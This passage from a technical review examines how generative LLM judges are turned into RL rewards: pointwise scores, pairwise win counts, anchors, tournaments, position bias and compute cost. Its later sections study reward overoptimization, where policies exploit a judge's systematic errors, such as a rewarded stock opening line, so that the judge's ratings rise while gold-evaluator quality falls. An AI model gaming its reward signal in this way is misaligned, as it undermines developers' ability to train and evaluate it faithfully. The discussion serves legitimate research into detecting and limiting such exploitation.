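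The policy results for STEP-GRM are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues used the judge to choose preference pairs for offline DPO on a 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy's average on two chat benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 48.8, compared with 47.1 for the best alternative judges. The alternatives did not include the same judge trained only on outcomes, so the advantage could come from STEP-GRM's data or the very large model that annotated it, rather than from supervising the reasoning. Offline DPO is also an undemanding test of the judge, because the policy does not adapt its answers to the judge over repeated rounds.

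In EnGRICH, Li and colleagues compared several judges by using each to train a 4-billion-parameter policy for 100 GRPO steps. On a test of following precise instructions, the policy's score fell from 84.8% to 83.7% with the outcome-only judge and rose to 87.1% with EnGRICH. On creative writing, it rose from 15.2% to 19.2% with the outcome-only judge and to 21.4% with EnGRICH. These runs were short, and a policy may need more than 100 steps to start exploiting a judge's weaknesses.

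Li and colleagues also tested two earlier ways of rewarding critiques for resembling human ones. One, from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, likewise extended human critiques to pairs that had only a label. Policies trained with these judges scored within about half a point of the outcome-only result on all three tests.

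## Turning judgements into rewards

Software can turn a judge's text into a reward in several ways. It can read a score from the end of the judge's analysis, calculate one from the probabilities the judge assigned to its words, or count how many comparisons an answer won. These methods differ greatly in how much compute they need, and they can reinforce different answers even when the judgements are the same.

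### Scoring each answer separately

A pointwise judge reads one answer and gives it a score $s$, which becomes the reward ($r = s$). Scoring a group of $G$ answers therefore takes $G$ judgements. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had judges give whole-number scores from 0 to 9. With only ten levels, answers from the same policy often tie, and tied answers receive the same advantage however much they differ.

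A finer scale helps only up to a point. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. In preliminary tests, steps of 0.1 often produced scores that the judge's own analysis did not support.

Noise in the judge's scores is a further problem. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models to plan trips and write research reports using tools such as web search. As a policy improves, its answers become more alike, and the judge's scores can bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. When the judge repeatedly scored the same answers to one prompt, the scores varied about as much between repeats as between answers. GRPO's normalisation then magnifies this noise along with any real differences.

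The judge's token probabilities can provide a finer score at no extra cost. Before writing a digit, the judge assigns a probability $p(s)$ to each possible score. Liu and colleagues rescaled these to add up to 1 and used the expected score as the reward:

$$r = \sum_{s=0}^{9} s\,p(s)$$

If the judge gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the reward is 7.4. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 7.1. Taking only the most probable digit would give 7 both times. Averaging by probability requires access to the judge's probabilities, and it adds little when nearly all the probability falls on one digit.

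### The probability of the preferred answer

Developers can turn a pairwise verdict into a score in a similar way. In the version that Wang and colleagues used as their baseline in *RRC*, the policy writes a reference answer $y_{\text{ref}}$ by always choosing its most probable next token. The judge compares each sampled answer $y$ with this reference, and the reward is the probability of the letter that stands for $y$:

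$$r = \pi_\phi(\text{A} \mid x, y, y_{\text{ref}})$$

This also takes $G$ judgements, plus one extra answer from the policy. If the judge prefers two answers to the reference with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, their rewards still differ.

When a judge reasons before giving its verdict, the verdict's probability loses most of its information about how much better one answer is than the other. The judge has usually already written which answer is better, so the final letter is almost certain, and its probability mainly shows that the verdict follows from the analysis. Wang and colleagues measured this effect in a pointwise judge that reasons before labelling an answer. Of its probabilities for the positive label, 42.3% were below 0.1 and 46.0% were above 0.9, with only 11.7% in between. Bai and colleagues had encountered the same problem in 2022.

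Removing the reasoning did not solve the problem. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a fixed model, the policy scored 35.1% when trained with an 8-billion-parameter judge that gave direct verdicts and 35.8% with one that reasoned. Averaging the probability over several analyses did not help either. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the policy scored 30.1%, compared with 31.4% for a single analysis. This may be because each answer is still compared with only one reference. If two answers are both clearly better than the reference, nearly every analysis favours them, and both averages are close to 1.

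### Counting wins within a group

A judge can instead compare the policy's answers with each other. Liu and colleagues defined the reward as an answer's win rate against the rest of its group:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}\big[y_i \succ y_j\big]$$

This uses only the verdicts, so the collapsed probabilities don't matter. However, the number of pairs, $G(G-1)/2$, grows with the square of the group size $G$. Eight answers make 28 pairs, and 16 make 120.

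Suppose the policy writes four answers. A beats B, C and D, while B beats C, C beats D, and D beats B. The wins are 3, 1, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. Now suppose the judge makes one mistake and prefers D to A:

| Answer | Wins | Advantage | Wins after the mistake | Advantage after the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +1.73 | 2 | +1 |
| B | 1 | −0.58 | 1 | −1 |
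| C | 1 | −0.58 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 1 | −0.58 | 2 | +1 |

One wrong verdict out of six makes training reinforce D as strongly as A, instead of discouraging it. The mistake also makes training discourage B and C more strongly, although the verdicts on them have not changed. In a larger group, each verdict has less effect.

Win rates also lose information about how far apart the answers are in quality. If the judge ranks four answers consistently, the wins are 3, 2, 1 and 0 and the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the answers differ greatly or barely. Wang and colleagues argue that win counts do reflect such gaps, because a much better answer beats more rivals. This holds only when the judge's verdicts on close pairs are mixed.

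Ignoring the size of the gaps can help if the judge's scores are unreliable. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a paper on image generation, converted an existing reward model's scores into win rates. Training directly on the scores had made the images drift towards a dark style, and training on win rates from the same reward model greatly reduced this drift.

The average win rate in a group is always one half, however good the answers are, so it cannot show whether the policy is improving. Liu and colleagues tracked progress by comparing the policy's answers with GPT-4o's. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a separate benchmark for the same reason.

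### Pivots, anchors and lists

Comparing every answer with a single pivot avoids the quadratic cost. In RLLM, Whitehouse and colleagues picked one of the policy's own answers at random as the pivot. A plain win or loss would allow only two reward levels, so their judge scored both answers from 0 to 10. The reward for answer $i$ is its average score over the two orders:

$$r_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[s_i(y_i, y_{\text{pivot}}) + s_i(y_{\text{pivot}}, y_i)\big]$$

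The weakness is that the judge never compares the other answers with each other. Its judgements may show clearly that two answers beat the pivot without showing which of the two is better.

ArenaRL therefore uses a pivot only for a preliminary ranking, which sets the pairings for a knockout tournament. The pivot is the answer the policy writes when it always chooses its most probable token. In the first round, the top-ranked answer faces the bottom-ranked one, the second faces the second-to-last, and so on. An answer's final rank depends mainly on how many rounds it survives. If the pairings were random, the two best answers could meet in the first round, and one would end up ranked among the worst. For eight answers, the two stages take about 14 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 28. The researchers found the resulting advantages nearly as accurate as those from all pairs.

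Wang and colleagues compare every answer with several fixed anchors, $a_1, \dots, a_n$, which a reference policy writes before training starts. The reward is proportional to the number of anchors an answer beats:

$$r_i = \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[y_i \succ a_k\big]$$

Because the anchors stay the same, the average reward can rise as the policy improves. Two nearly identical answers will also tend to beat the same anchors and receive equal rewards. But a policy that improves enough to beat every anchor would get the maximum reward for every answer, leaving no training signal. In the experiments, 8 or 16 anchors gave most of the benefit. Performance levelled off or fell slightly at 256, which the researchers attribute to anchors that were too similar to add much.

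In listwise judging, the judge reads several answers together and scores them all:

$$(s_1, \dots, s_k) = J(x, y_1, \dots, y_k)$$

If an answer appears in several lists, its reward can be its average score. Yang and colleagues had the judge pick winners instead. In one version, it reads four answers at a time and sends two through to the next round, with one point for each win. The researchers reshuffle the answers, repeat the tournament $M$ times, and rescale each answer's points $p_i$ to lie between 0 and 1:

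$$r_i = \frac{p_i - \min_j p_j}{\max_j p_j - \min_j p_j}$$

When a judge compares answers in a list, its preference between two of them can depend on the others. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) shows that when judges compared generated images, adding one worse candidate could change which image won. Pairwise win counts are less vulnerable because a new answer that loses every comparison adds one win to each of the others, and GRPO subtracts this win when it centres the rewards.

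### Position bias and unusable verdicts

Any method that shows the judge more than one answer has to deal with position bias. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that reversing the order of two answers led to inconsistent verdicts 25.3% of the time for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 76.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Large models also have this bias. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges pick the better of two summaries, and reversing the order changed the winner in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

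Developers cannot correct for this with one fixed adjustment, because the bias varies in size and direction. Earlier studies most often found a preference for the first answer, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found a preference for the second in all three of its judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in both orders for 794 pairs and the first position for only one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality. This is likely to be a problem for GRPO, because it compares answers that the same policy wrote to the same prompt, and these are often similar in quality.

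The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders, which takes twice as many judge calls. If the judge gives scores, developers can add each answer's scores from the two orders, as ArenaRL does, so that a constant bonus for one position cancels out. If the judge names only a winner, they need a rule for contradictory verdicts. Raychev and colleagues discarded such pairs, which suits DPO because it can train on the remaining ones. Discarding pairs is more awkward when comparing a group of answers, because some answers then have fewer comparisons than others.

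*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording a contradiction as a tie. In the four-answer example, a tie between A and D would give A 2.5 wins and D 1.5, with advantages of +1.63 for A, −0.82 for B and C, and 0 for D. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), which uses a judge to choose among finished solutions, picks the winner of a contradictory pair at random. Doing this in training would give each answer the same expected number of wins as a tie, but with more noise. The judge in that system can also declare no preference, because a forced choice between two equally good answers is mostly noise.

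Wang and colleagues randomized which answer came first instead of running the judge on both orders. This turns a systematic position bias into random error that partly averages out over many comparisons.

Some judgements contain no usable verdict at all. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges only to imitate a larger model, 5–10% of the outputs had problems such as endless repetition. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

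$$r(s,\hat{s}) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the judge gives no valid score} \\ 1 - (\hat{s}-s)^2/81 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the judge's score and $s$ the correct one. A valid score that is as wrong as possible still earns 0, so the judge always does better by giving one. Invalid outputs fell below 1%. Developers still need a rule for those that remain. Treating them as zeros would punish the policy for the judge's failure, so judging the answer again seems safer.

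### Replacing probabilities with rankings

Wang and colleagues trained a scalar reward model and a generative judge on the same preference data. The generative judge was clearly better at choosing between two answers, but using its token probabilities as rewards produced only slightly better policies. The researchers concluded that the judge was good at comparing answers and that converting its judgements to scores wasted this ability. Their method, Ranking-based Reward Construction (RRC), instead rewards each answer by how many comparisons it wins, either against others in its group or against fixed anchors.

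They also had the judge compare each pair eight times and took a majority vote. The votes help to resolve cycles such as the one in the four-answer example, where B beats C, C beats D, and D beats B. Let $w_{ji}$ be the number of votes for answer $j$ over answer $i$. The Kemeny rule, from voting theory, picks the ranking that overrules the fewest votes:

$$\min_{\text{ranking}} \sum_{i \text{ above } j} w_{ji}$$

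Suppose A wins all its comparisons unanimously, B beats C by 7 votes to 1, C beats D by 6 to 2, and D beats B by 5 to 3. The ranking A, B, C, D contradicts 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 votes. Ranking the last three as D, B, C would contradict 10, and C, D, B would contradict 12. Checking every ranking is slow for large groups, so the researchers settle the most lopsided pairs first. Here, B over C and C over D put B above D, so they drop D's 5 to 3 win over B.

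The rewards are now proportional to 3, 2, 1 and 0, and B's advantage changes from −0.58 to +0.45. The repair can also correct the mistake in the earlier example. If D had beaten A by only 5 votes to 3, the stronger verdicts for A over B, B over C and C over D would have outweighed that result. The repair assumes that a consistent ranking exists, so it places B above D even though the judge slightly preferred D when comparing the two directly. In practice the repair seems worthwhile, since dropping it lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter judge and 1.9 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

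The policy in the main experiment was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that generated eight answers to each prompt. The reward models in the table also have 8 billion parameters. Language models graded the chat benchmark, while the maths problems have known answers.

| Source of reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 42.0 |
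| Preferred-token probability | 35.8 | 41.2 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 46.4 |
| Wins within the group, eight votes | 40.0 | 47.4 |
| Wins against eight anchors | 39.4 | 47.8 |
| Wins against eight anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 48.6 |

The best version raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 35.8% to 41.3%. Anchors account for 3.6 points of this gain and voting for the other 1.9. The improvement in maths is reassuring because it can't come from a language model grader sharing the judge's preferences. Extra computation doesn't explain the gains either. With a 3-billion-parameter judge and an equal number of judgements, counting wins within the group scored 36.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 32.8% for the probability method with majority voting. The benefit was smaller when the policy answered without reasoning first. Anchors then raised the score from 32.3% to 35.2%, and voting brought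 no further gain.

RRC multiplies the number of wins by $\alpha = 0.1$ and, when the policy reasons first, adds a point for using the required format. The factor $\alpha$ then determines how much the ranking counts relative to the format, which may be why results got worse when $\alpha$ rose above 1. Without the format point, $\alpha$ would normally cancel out in GRPO, as the consistency bonus did for Raychev and colleagues.

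### The case for pointwise judges

Hu and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the gap between judges' benchmark results and their usefulness in policy training. They attribute the gap partly to the dominance of pairwise judges, which are easy to train and test on existing preference data but take a lot of compute to use in GRPO. Their alternative, CE-RM-4B, is a pointwise judge with 4 billion parameters.

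Pointwise scores are useful in GRPO only if they are comparable within a group. If a judge chooses new criteria for each answer, it may mark one down for missing detail and praise another for brevity. CE-RM-4B therefore writes its criteria from the prompt alone and applies them to the whole group. In a preliminary test with a larger model, Qwen3-Max, shared criteria raised accuracy from 79.8% to 83.0% on a benchmark with six answers per prompt, compared with 81.5% for criteria written separately for each answer. On a benchmark with only two answers per prompt, sharing criteria made almost no difference.

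The judge learns from ordinary preference pairs. For each prompt, it writes four sets of criteria and uses each set to evaluate the better and the worse answer twice. A set of criteria earns the share of comparisons in which the better answer scores higher:

$$R_{\text{criteria}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[s^{+}_{j} > s^{-}_{k}\big]$$

Here $n = 2$ is the number of evaluations per answer, and $s^{+}$ and $s^{-}$ are the scores of the better and worse answers. If three of the four comparisons are correct, the criteria receive a reward of 0.75.

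Hu and colleagues then used the judge to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy for 250 steps, with eight answers per prompt. The policy's score on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark graded by a language model, rose from 14.4% to 49.1%. It reached 39.9% when trained with a version of the judge without shared criteria, and 39.4% with an existing 32-billion-parameter pointwise judge. With four answers per prompt instead of eight, judging each answer four times and averaging the scores raised the result from 42.9% to 48.0%, perhaps because averaging broke ties.

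These results show that a pointwise judge can work well, but not that it beats a pairwise one, because none of the comparison policies were trained with a pairwise judge. RRC likewise doesn't show that a pairwise judge beats a good pointwise one, because its generative baseline was a token probability, which is weaker than a written score based on shared criteria. The two sets of experiments also used different policies, training prompts and judges, so comparing their scores can't establish which kind of judge is better.

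Whitehouse and colleagues compared the formats directly. The 49.2% win rate in their chat experiment came from comparing all pairs. With the same untrained judge, the policy reached 48.1% with lists of three, 46.2% with pointwise scores and 42.8% with a pivot. Comparing each response to a pivot takes less compute than comparing all pairs, but here it did worse than scoring each response on its own.

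### What judging costs

The number of judgements depends heavily on the method. For a group of eight answers, with each comparison made in one order only, the counts are as follows:

| Method | Judgements |
|---|---|
| Tournament in groups of four | 3 per repeat |
| Single pivot from the group | 7 |
| Written score, expected score or preferred-token probability | 8 |
| Pivot followed by a knockout | 14 |
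| All pairs | 28 |
| All lists of three | 56 |
| Eight fixed anchors | 64 |

Anchors require fewer comparisons than all pairs only when there are fewer than $(G-1)/2$ of them, which for eight answers means at most three. They are more useful in large groups. For 64 answers, eight anchors require 512 comparisons instead of the 2,016 needed for all pairs.

Yang and colleagues measured both time and results when training a 7-billion-parameter policy to write long research reports. The policy wrote eight reports per prompt, and a 72-billion-parameter model judged them. The tournaments in this table compare two reports at a time:

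| Method | Judgements per prompt | Training time (hours) | Score after 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise (average of five variants) | 8 | 11.5 | 39.0 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 |
| Tournament, one repeat | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 |
| Tournament, two repeats | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 |
| Tournament, three repeats | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 |
| Tournament, four repeats | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 |

Comparing all pairs took almost eight times as long as pointwise scoring. A single tournament took five times as long as pointwise scoring despite needing fewer judgements, so the number of judgements is a poor guide to time. The judge has to read two long reports for each comparison, and each tournament round has to wait for the previous one, but it's unclear whether this explains the whole difference.

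The scores favour comparison, with reservations. By step 1,100, the best tournament reached 55.1, while the best pointwise variant had caught up with all pairs (50.7 against 50.6). However, each result comes from a single training run, and the drop from 52.3 to 46.3 with a fourth repeat suggests that chance matters a good deal. The model that supplied the rewards also graded the final reports.

Training time can also greatly understate the computation used. In RRC, eight anchors with eight votes require 512 judgements per prompt, while the probability method requires 8, yet training took 11.8 hours with the former and 10.5 with the latter. Wang and colleagues ran eight copies of the judge alongside the policy, so much of the judging overlapped with other work. It is still odd that comparing all pairs took longer than using anchors without voting (13.2 hours versus 10.6), since it needed fewer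 than half as many comparisons.

A reasoning judge takes a lot of compute even when it scores each answer only once. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge, and 1,200 steps took about 120 hours. The compute needed depends on how much text the judge generates. Their 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 43 tokens of reasoning at its lowest setting, 200 at the middle one and 982 at the highest. Agreement with the gold evaluator, on a scale where 100 is perfect, rose from 79.9 to 86.0 and then 89.3. At about 1,000 tokens per judgement, scoring eight answers takes roughly 8,000 tokens of reasoning, and comparing all 28 pairs would take 28,000, while the policy's eight answers could total at most about 16,000.

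When Liu and colleagues switched from pointwise to pairwise judging on the same hardware, training took about six times as long, so they did not run larger pairwise experiments.

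## Why an accurate judge can be a poor training signal

A judge with higher static accuracy, meaning it agrees with reference labels more often, does not reliably produce a better policy. Higher accuracy is nonetheless the usual argument for spending extra compute on a reasoning judge. Testing whether a more accurate judge produces a better policy requires a measure of policy quality that does not come from the judge.

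### The gold-evaluator design

Human raters could supply that measure, but a single experiment may need many thousands of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a scalar reward model with 6 billion parameters as a gold evaluator, treating its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and used the gold evaluator to score the result at each stage.

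The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each reward model ($\beta$ here is not the KL penalty). The curve peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could move further from its starting point before its quality began to fall.

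Researchers still use this design. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) has a gold evaluator of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The gold evaluator is usually much larger, to imitate the fact that human preferences are too complex for any reward model to capture fully, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains. The design can't show whether people would like the outputs that the gold evaluator scores highly. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models tend to resemble one another, so a gold evaluator may share some of the smaller model's mistakes.

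### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Several studies have tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts the quality of the policy trained with it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the gold evaluator for the other nine. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of answers chosen by Best-of-N selection, but only 0.61 with the quality of policies trained by PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies.

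*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) predicted Best-of-N results better than training results. Across 113 reward models, its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with Best-of-N results. When 17 of the models were used to train policies, the scores could identify only the weak ones. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest scorers did worse because they were built from a different line of models than the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already responded to this problem by checking its benchmark's metrics against human preferences after full training runs.

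Most of these reward models are scalar, but generative judges have the same problem. Lai and colleagues found a weak correlation between accuracy and policy results on HelpSteer3, and the correlations on two other benchmarks were also weak, at 0.38 and 0.22.

One reason is that accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers a policy is likely to write, training must be slow, however accurate the ranking. The minimum training time is proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the rewards, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum tenfold. In an experiment, they compressed the scores of their gold evaluator without changing its rankings. The resulting reward model was perfectly accurate, but it improved the policy more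 slowly than models that ranked only about two-thirds of the policy's answer pairs correctly.

This matters less for some training methods. GRPO's normalisation largely undoes a uniform compression of scores, and DPO doesn't use scores.

The source of the test answers also matters. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on answers from other models and another only on the policy's own answers. The first was right on 76% of pairs from other models but only 59% of pairs from the policy. The second was right on 63% and 66%, respectively. Reward models like the first were poor training signals, which fits the RLLM result that judges trained on other models' answers produced worse policies. But testing on the policy's answers does not fully solve the problem. When Wen and colleagues did so, the correlation for PPO rose only from 0.61 to 0.65, and the correlation for Best-of-N fell.

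### A reversal in creative writing

Raychev and colleagues applied the gold-evaluator design to generative judges. They trained judges of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on Reddit story pairs that their gold evaluator had labelled. For each size, they trained a reasoning judge with GRPO and a direct-verdict judge with supervised learning. The reasoning judge agreed with the gold evaluator more often at every size.

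The researchers then used the judges to train policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters using online DPO. Every ten steps they collected stories from the policy, and the gold evaluator compared stories from different runs and stages of training. They converted the results into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. In the table, a positive number means that the policy trained by the direct-verdict judge had the higher peak Elo rating.

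| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of direct-verdict judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The less accurate type of judge trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings. Its policies led by an average of 126 rating points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 67%. Averaging each run's five best ratings, which depends less on a lucky peak, gave the same seven wins and an average lead of 107 points. The intervals in the table reflect only the limited number of comparisons. They don't include chance variation between training runs, and each setting had only one run per judge.

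A judge may also become more accurate during training without becoming a better training signal. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several stages of its training and trained a policy with each version. The judge was more accurate after 300 steps (82.3%) than after 250 (79.2%), but the earlier version trained the better policy. They suggest that GRPO, which rewards only the final verdict, may teach a judge reasoning that works on the labelled human stories but fails on the policy's stories. Without repeated runs, chance could also explain the difference between these two versions.

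Training the judge still helped. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, the policy peaked at 961 with the trained direct-verdict judge and 476 with the untrained one. With reasoning judges, the peaks were 803 with training and 542 without. The reasoning judge therefore led to a higher peak than the direct-verdict judge when both were untrained, but a lower one when both were trained.

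### Judge size, policy size and decline

Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the average of the five best ratings was 1,467 with a direct-verdict judge of the same size, 1,513 with one of 8 billion parameters and 1,630 with one of 14 billion. Gains were less steady with reasoning judges, where the average fell from 1,488 at 8 billion to 1,437 at 14 billion.

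Raychev and colleagues fitted a line to the ratings. With direct-verdict judges, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 points, and doubling the policy's size with a gain of 176. With reasoning judges, the gains were 116 and 119. The fit uses six coefficients for 16 results, so it describes these runs but is a weak basis for predicting others. It also doesn't settle how to divide a fixed budget between the judge and the policy. With direct-verdict judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge scored higher than the reverse (1,645 against 1,513). With reasoning judges, the larger judge and smaller policy scored higher (1,488 against 1,402).

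Many policies got worse after their peak, losing an average of 60 points by the end of training with direct-verdict judges and 130 with reasoning judges. The clearest case is the run in which the policy and its reasoning judge both had 4 billion parameters. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The two ratings are on separate scales, so only their directions can be compared, but this is the same pattern that Gao and colleagues found with scalar models.

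When a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge supplied the reward, larger policies also began to decline earlier. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when training ended. A more capable policy might find a judge's weaknesses sooner. Gao and colleagues saw no such effect with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, whose gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. But they tested only those two sizes and used scalar reward models, so neither study settles the question.

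Individual ratings are also noisy. At step 450, the trained reasoning judge's policy was rated 577 and the untrained judge's 414, but ten steps later the ratings were 501 and 542. A run's highest rating is therefore partly luck, and in practice developers have no gold evaluator for deciding when to stop training. A judge that produces a slightly worse but more stable policy may be safer.

### How far to trust the reversal

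The two types of judge differed in how the researchers trained them as well as in whether they reasoned, so the experiment can't show that reasoning makes a judge a worse training signal. A fairer test would use the same training objective for both, for example by training direct-verdict judges with GRPO too. Liu and colleagues found the opposite ranking in their experiments, which a later section describes.

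The choice of gold evaluator is a more serious problem. Like the direct-verdict judges, it is a Qwen3 model trained with supervised learning to give a verdict directly. If a small judge and the gold evaluator both overrate some kind of story, a policy that learns to write such stories will rise in both ratings. Raychev and colleagues suggest that on unfamiliar stories, both may fall back on the preferences of the original Qwen3 models. They propose comparing the gold evaluator with the Qwen3 model it was trained from, using stories the policies wrote early and late in training, but have not done so. The gold evaluator's agreement with Reddit votes was measured on human stories, so it is weak evidence that the evaluator is reliable on the policy's stories.

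Comparisons by a different judge gave the reversal little support. The researchers took the best-rated version of each policy in two of the settings and had a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compare their stories on 80 prompts. It picked the story from the policy trained with the direct-verdict judge 42 times, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. It picked that policy's story 17 times out of 40 in the setting with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 out of 40 in the setting with 14-billion-parameter judges.

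The gold ratings predict a much larger margin. Leads of 135 and 269 points imply expected win rates of about 68% and 82%, or about 60 wins in 80. The check can't determine which policy is better, but it suggests that the advantage is smaller than the gold ratings indicate. The check used different criteria and showed each pair in only one order, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

The policy's stories also lost variety despite their high ratings. In the run where the policy and the direct-verdict judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak had the same opening line. Neither the judge nor the gold evaluator could penalise this, because each compares two stories written for one prompt and the repetition is noticeable only across many stories.

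The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that static accuracy is a poor way to choose between judges, but weak evidence for preferring direct verdicts. The stories were all short fiction and the models all came from one family, so even the first conclusion needs testing on other kinds of text and other model families.

### Two judges with different errors

Part of the explanation may be that accuracy counts a judge's errors without regard to where they fall. Raychev and colleagues show why this matters for DPO. Take a pair of answers, and let $\Delta$ be how much the policy has raised the log-probability of the better answer relative to the worse one since training began. The loss is $\ell_{+} = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ if the judge picks the better answer and $\ell_{-} = -\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ if it picks the worse one, with $\beta$ as in the DPO loss. The difference between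 the two gradients is

$$\nabla \ell_{-} - \nabla \ell_{+} = \beta\,\nabla\Delta$$

A wrong verdict shifts the policy update by an amount that depends on which pair of responses the judge compared, so two judges that make the same number of mistakes can push the policy in different directions.

Suppose, for example, that some stories open with a stock dramatic line that always makes them worse. When exactly one of two stories has the line, Judge 1 wrongly picks that story, but it judges all other pairs correctly. Judge 2 picks the wrong story in a random 20% of pairs, regardless of the line. If $p$ is the share of pairs in which exactly one story has the line, Judge 1's accuracy is $1 - p$ and Judge 2's is always 0.8. On a test set with $p = 0.1$, Judge 1 scores 90% and Judge 2 scores 80%.

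Now consider what each judge teaches. At the start of training $\Delta = 0$, and a pair on which the judge errs with probability $e$ moves the policy towards the better answer with an average strength proportional to $1 - 2e$:

| | Pairs where only one story has the line | All other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Judge 2 | +0.6 | +0.6 |

Judge 2's random errors weaken the signal to 60% of its full strength, but on average it still favors the better response in both kinds of pair. With more steps or more data, the policy can make up much of the lost progress. The policy learns everything else faster from Judge 1, but it also learns to use the line. More training makes this worse because Judge 1's errors all reward the line.

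As the policy learns, $p$ changes. If each story has the line with probability $f$, independently of the others, then $p = 2f(1-f)$:

| Stories with the line ($f$) | Pairs with one such story ($p$) | Judge 1's accuracy | Judge 2's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| 11.3% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 94.7% | 10% | 90% | 80% |

Judge 1 falls behind once $p$ passes 0.2, when only about one story in nine has the line. The line also spreads faster at first, because it is rewarded in more pairs as it becomes more common. Judge 1's score on the original test set stays at 90% throughout.

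The last row is perhaps the most worrying. When nearly every story has the line, the two stories in a pair rarely differ in whether they have it, so Judge 1 is again right 90% of the time, even on the policy's own stories. A developer who tested the judge only at the beginning and end of training would find nothing wrong with it.

GRPO would expose the policy to the error more often than pairs do. With $f$ at 5.3%, about 35% of groups of eight contain at least one story with the line. If the reward counts wins within the group, a story with the line would get the highest reward in each of those groups, even though the judge is right on 90% of pairs.

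The model is deliberately unfavorable to Judge 1. If the policy never writes the line, Judge 1 never errs and is the better judge. Real features are also seldom bad in every answer. Gao and colleagues give the example of length, which may correlate with quality in the training data but stop doing so once answers become very long.

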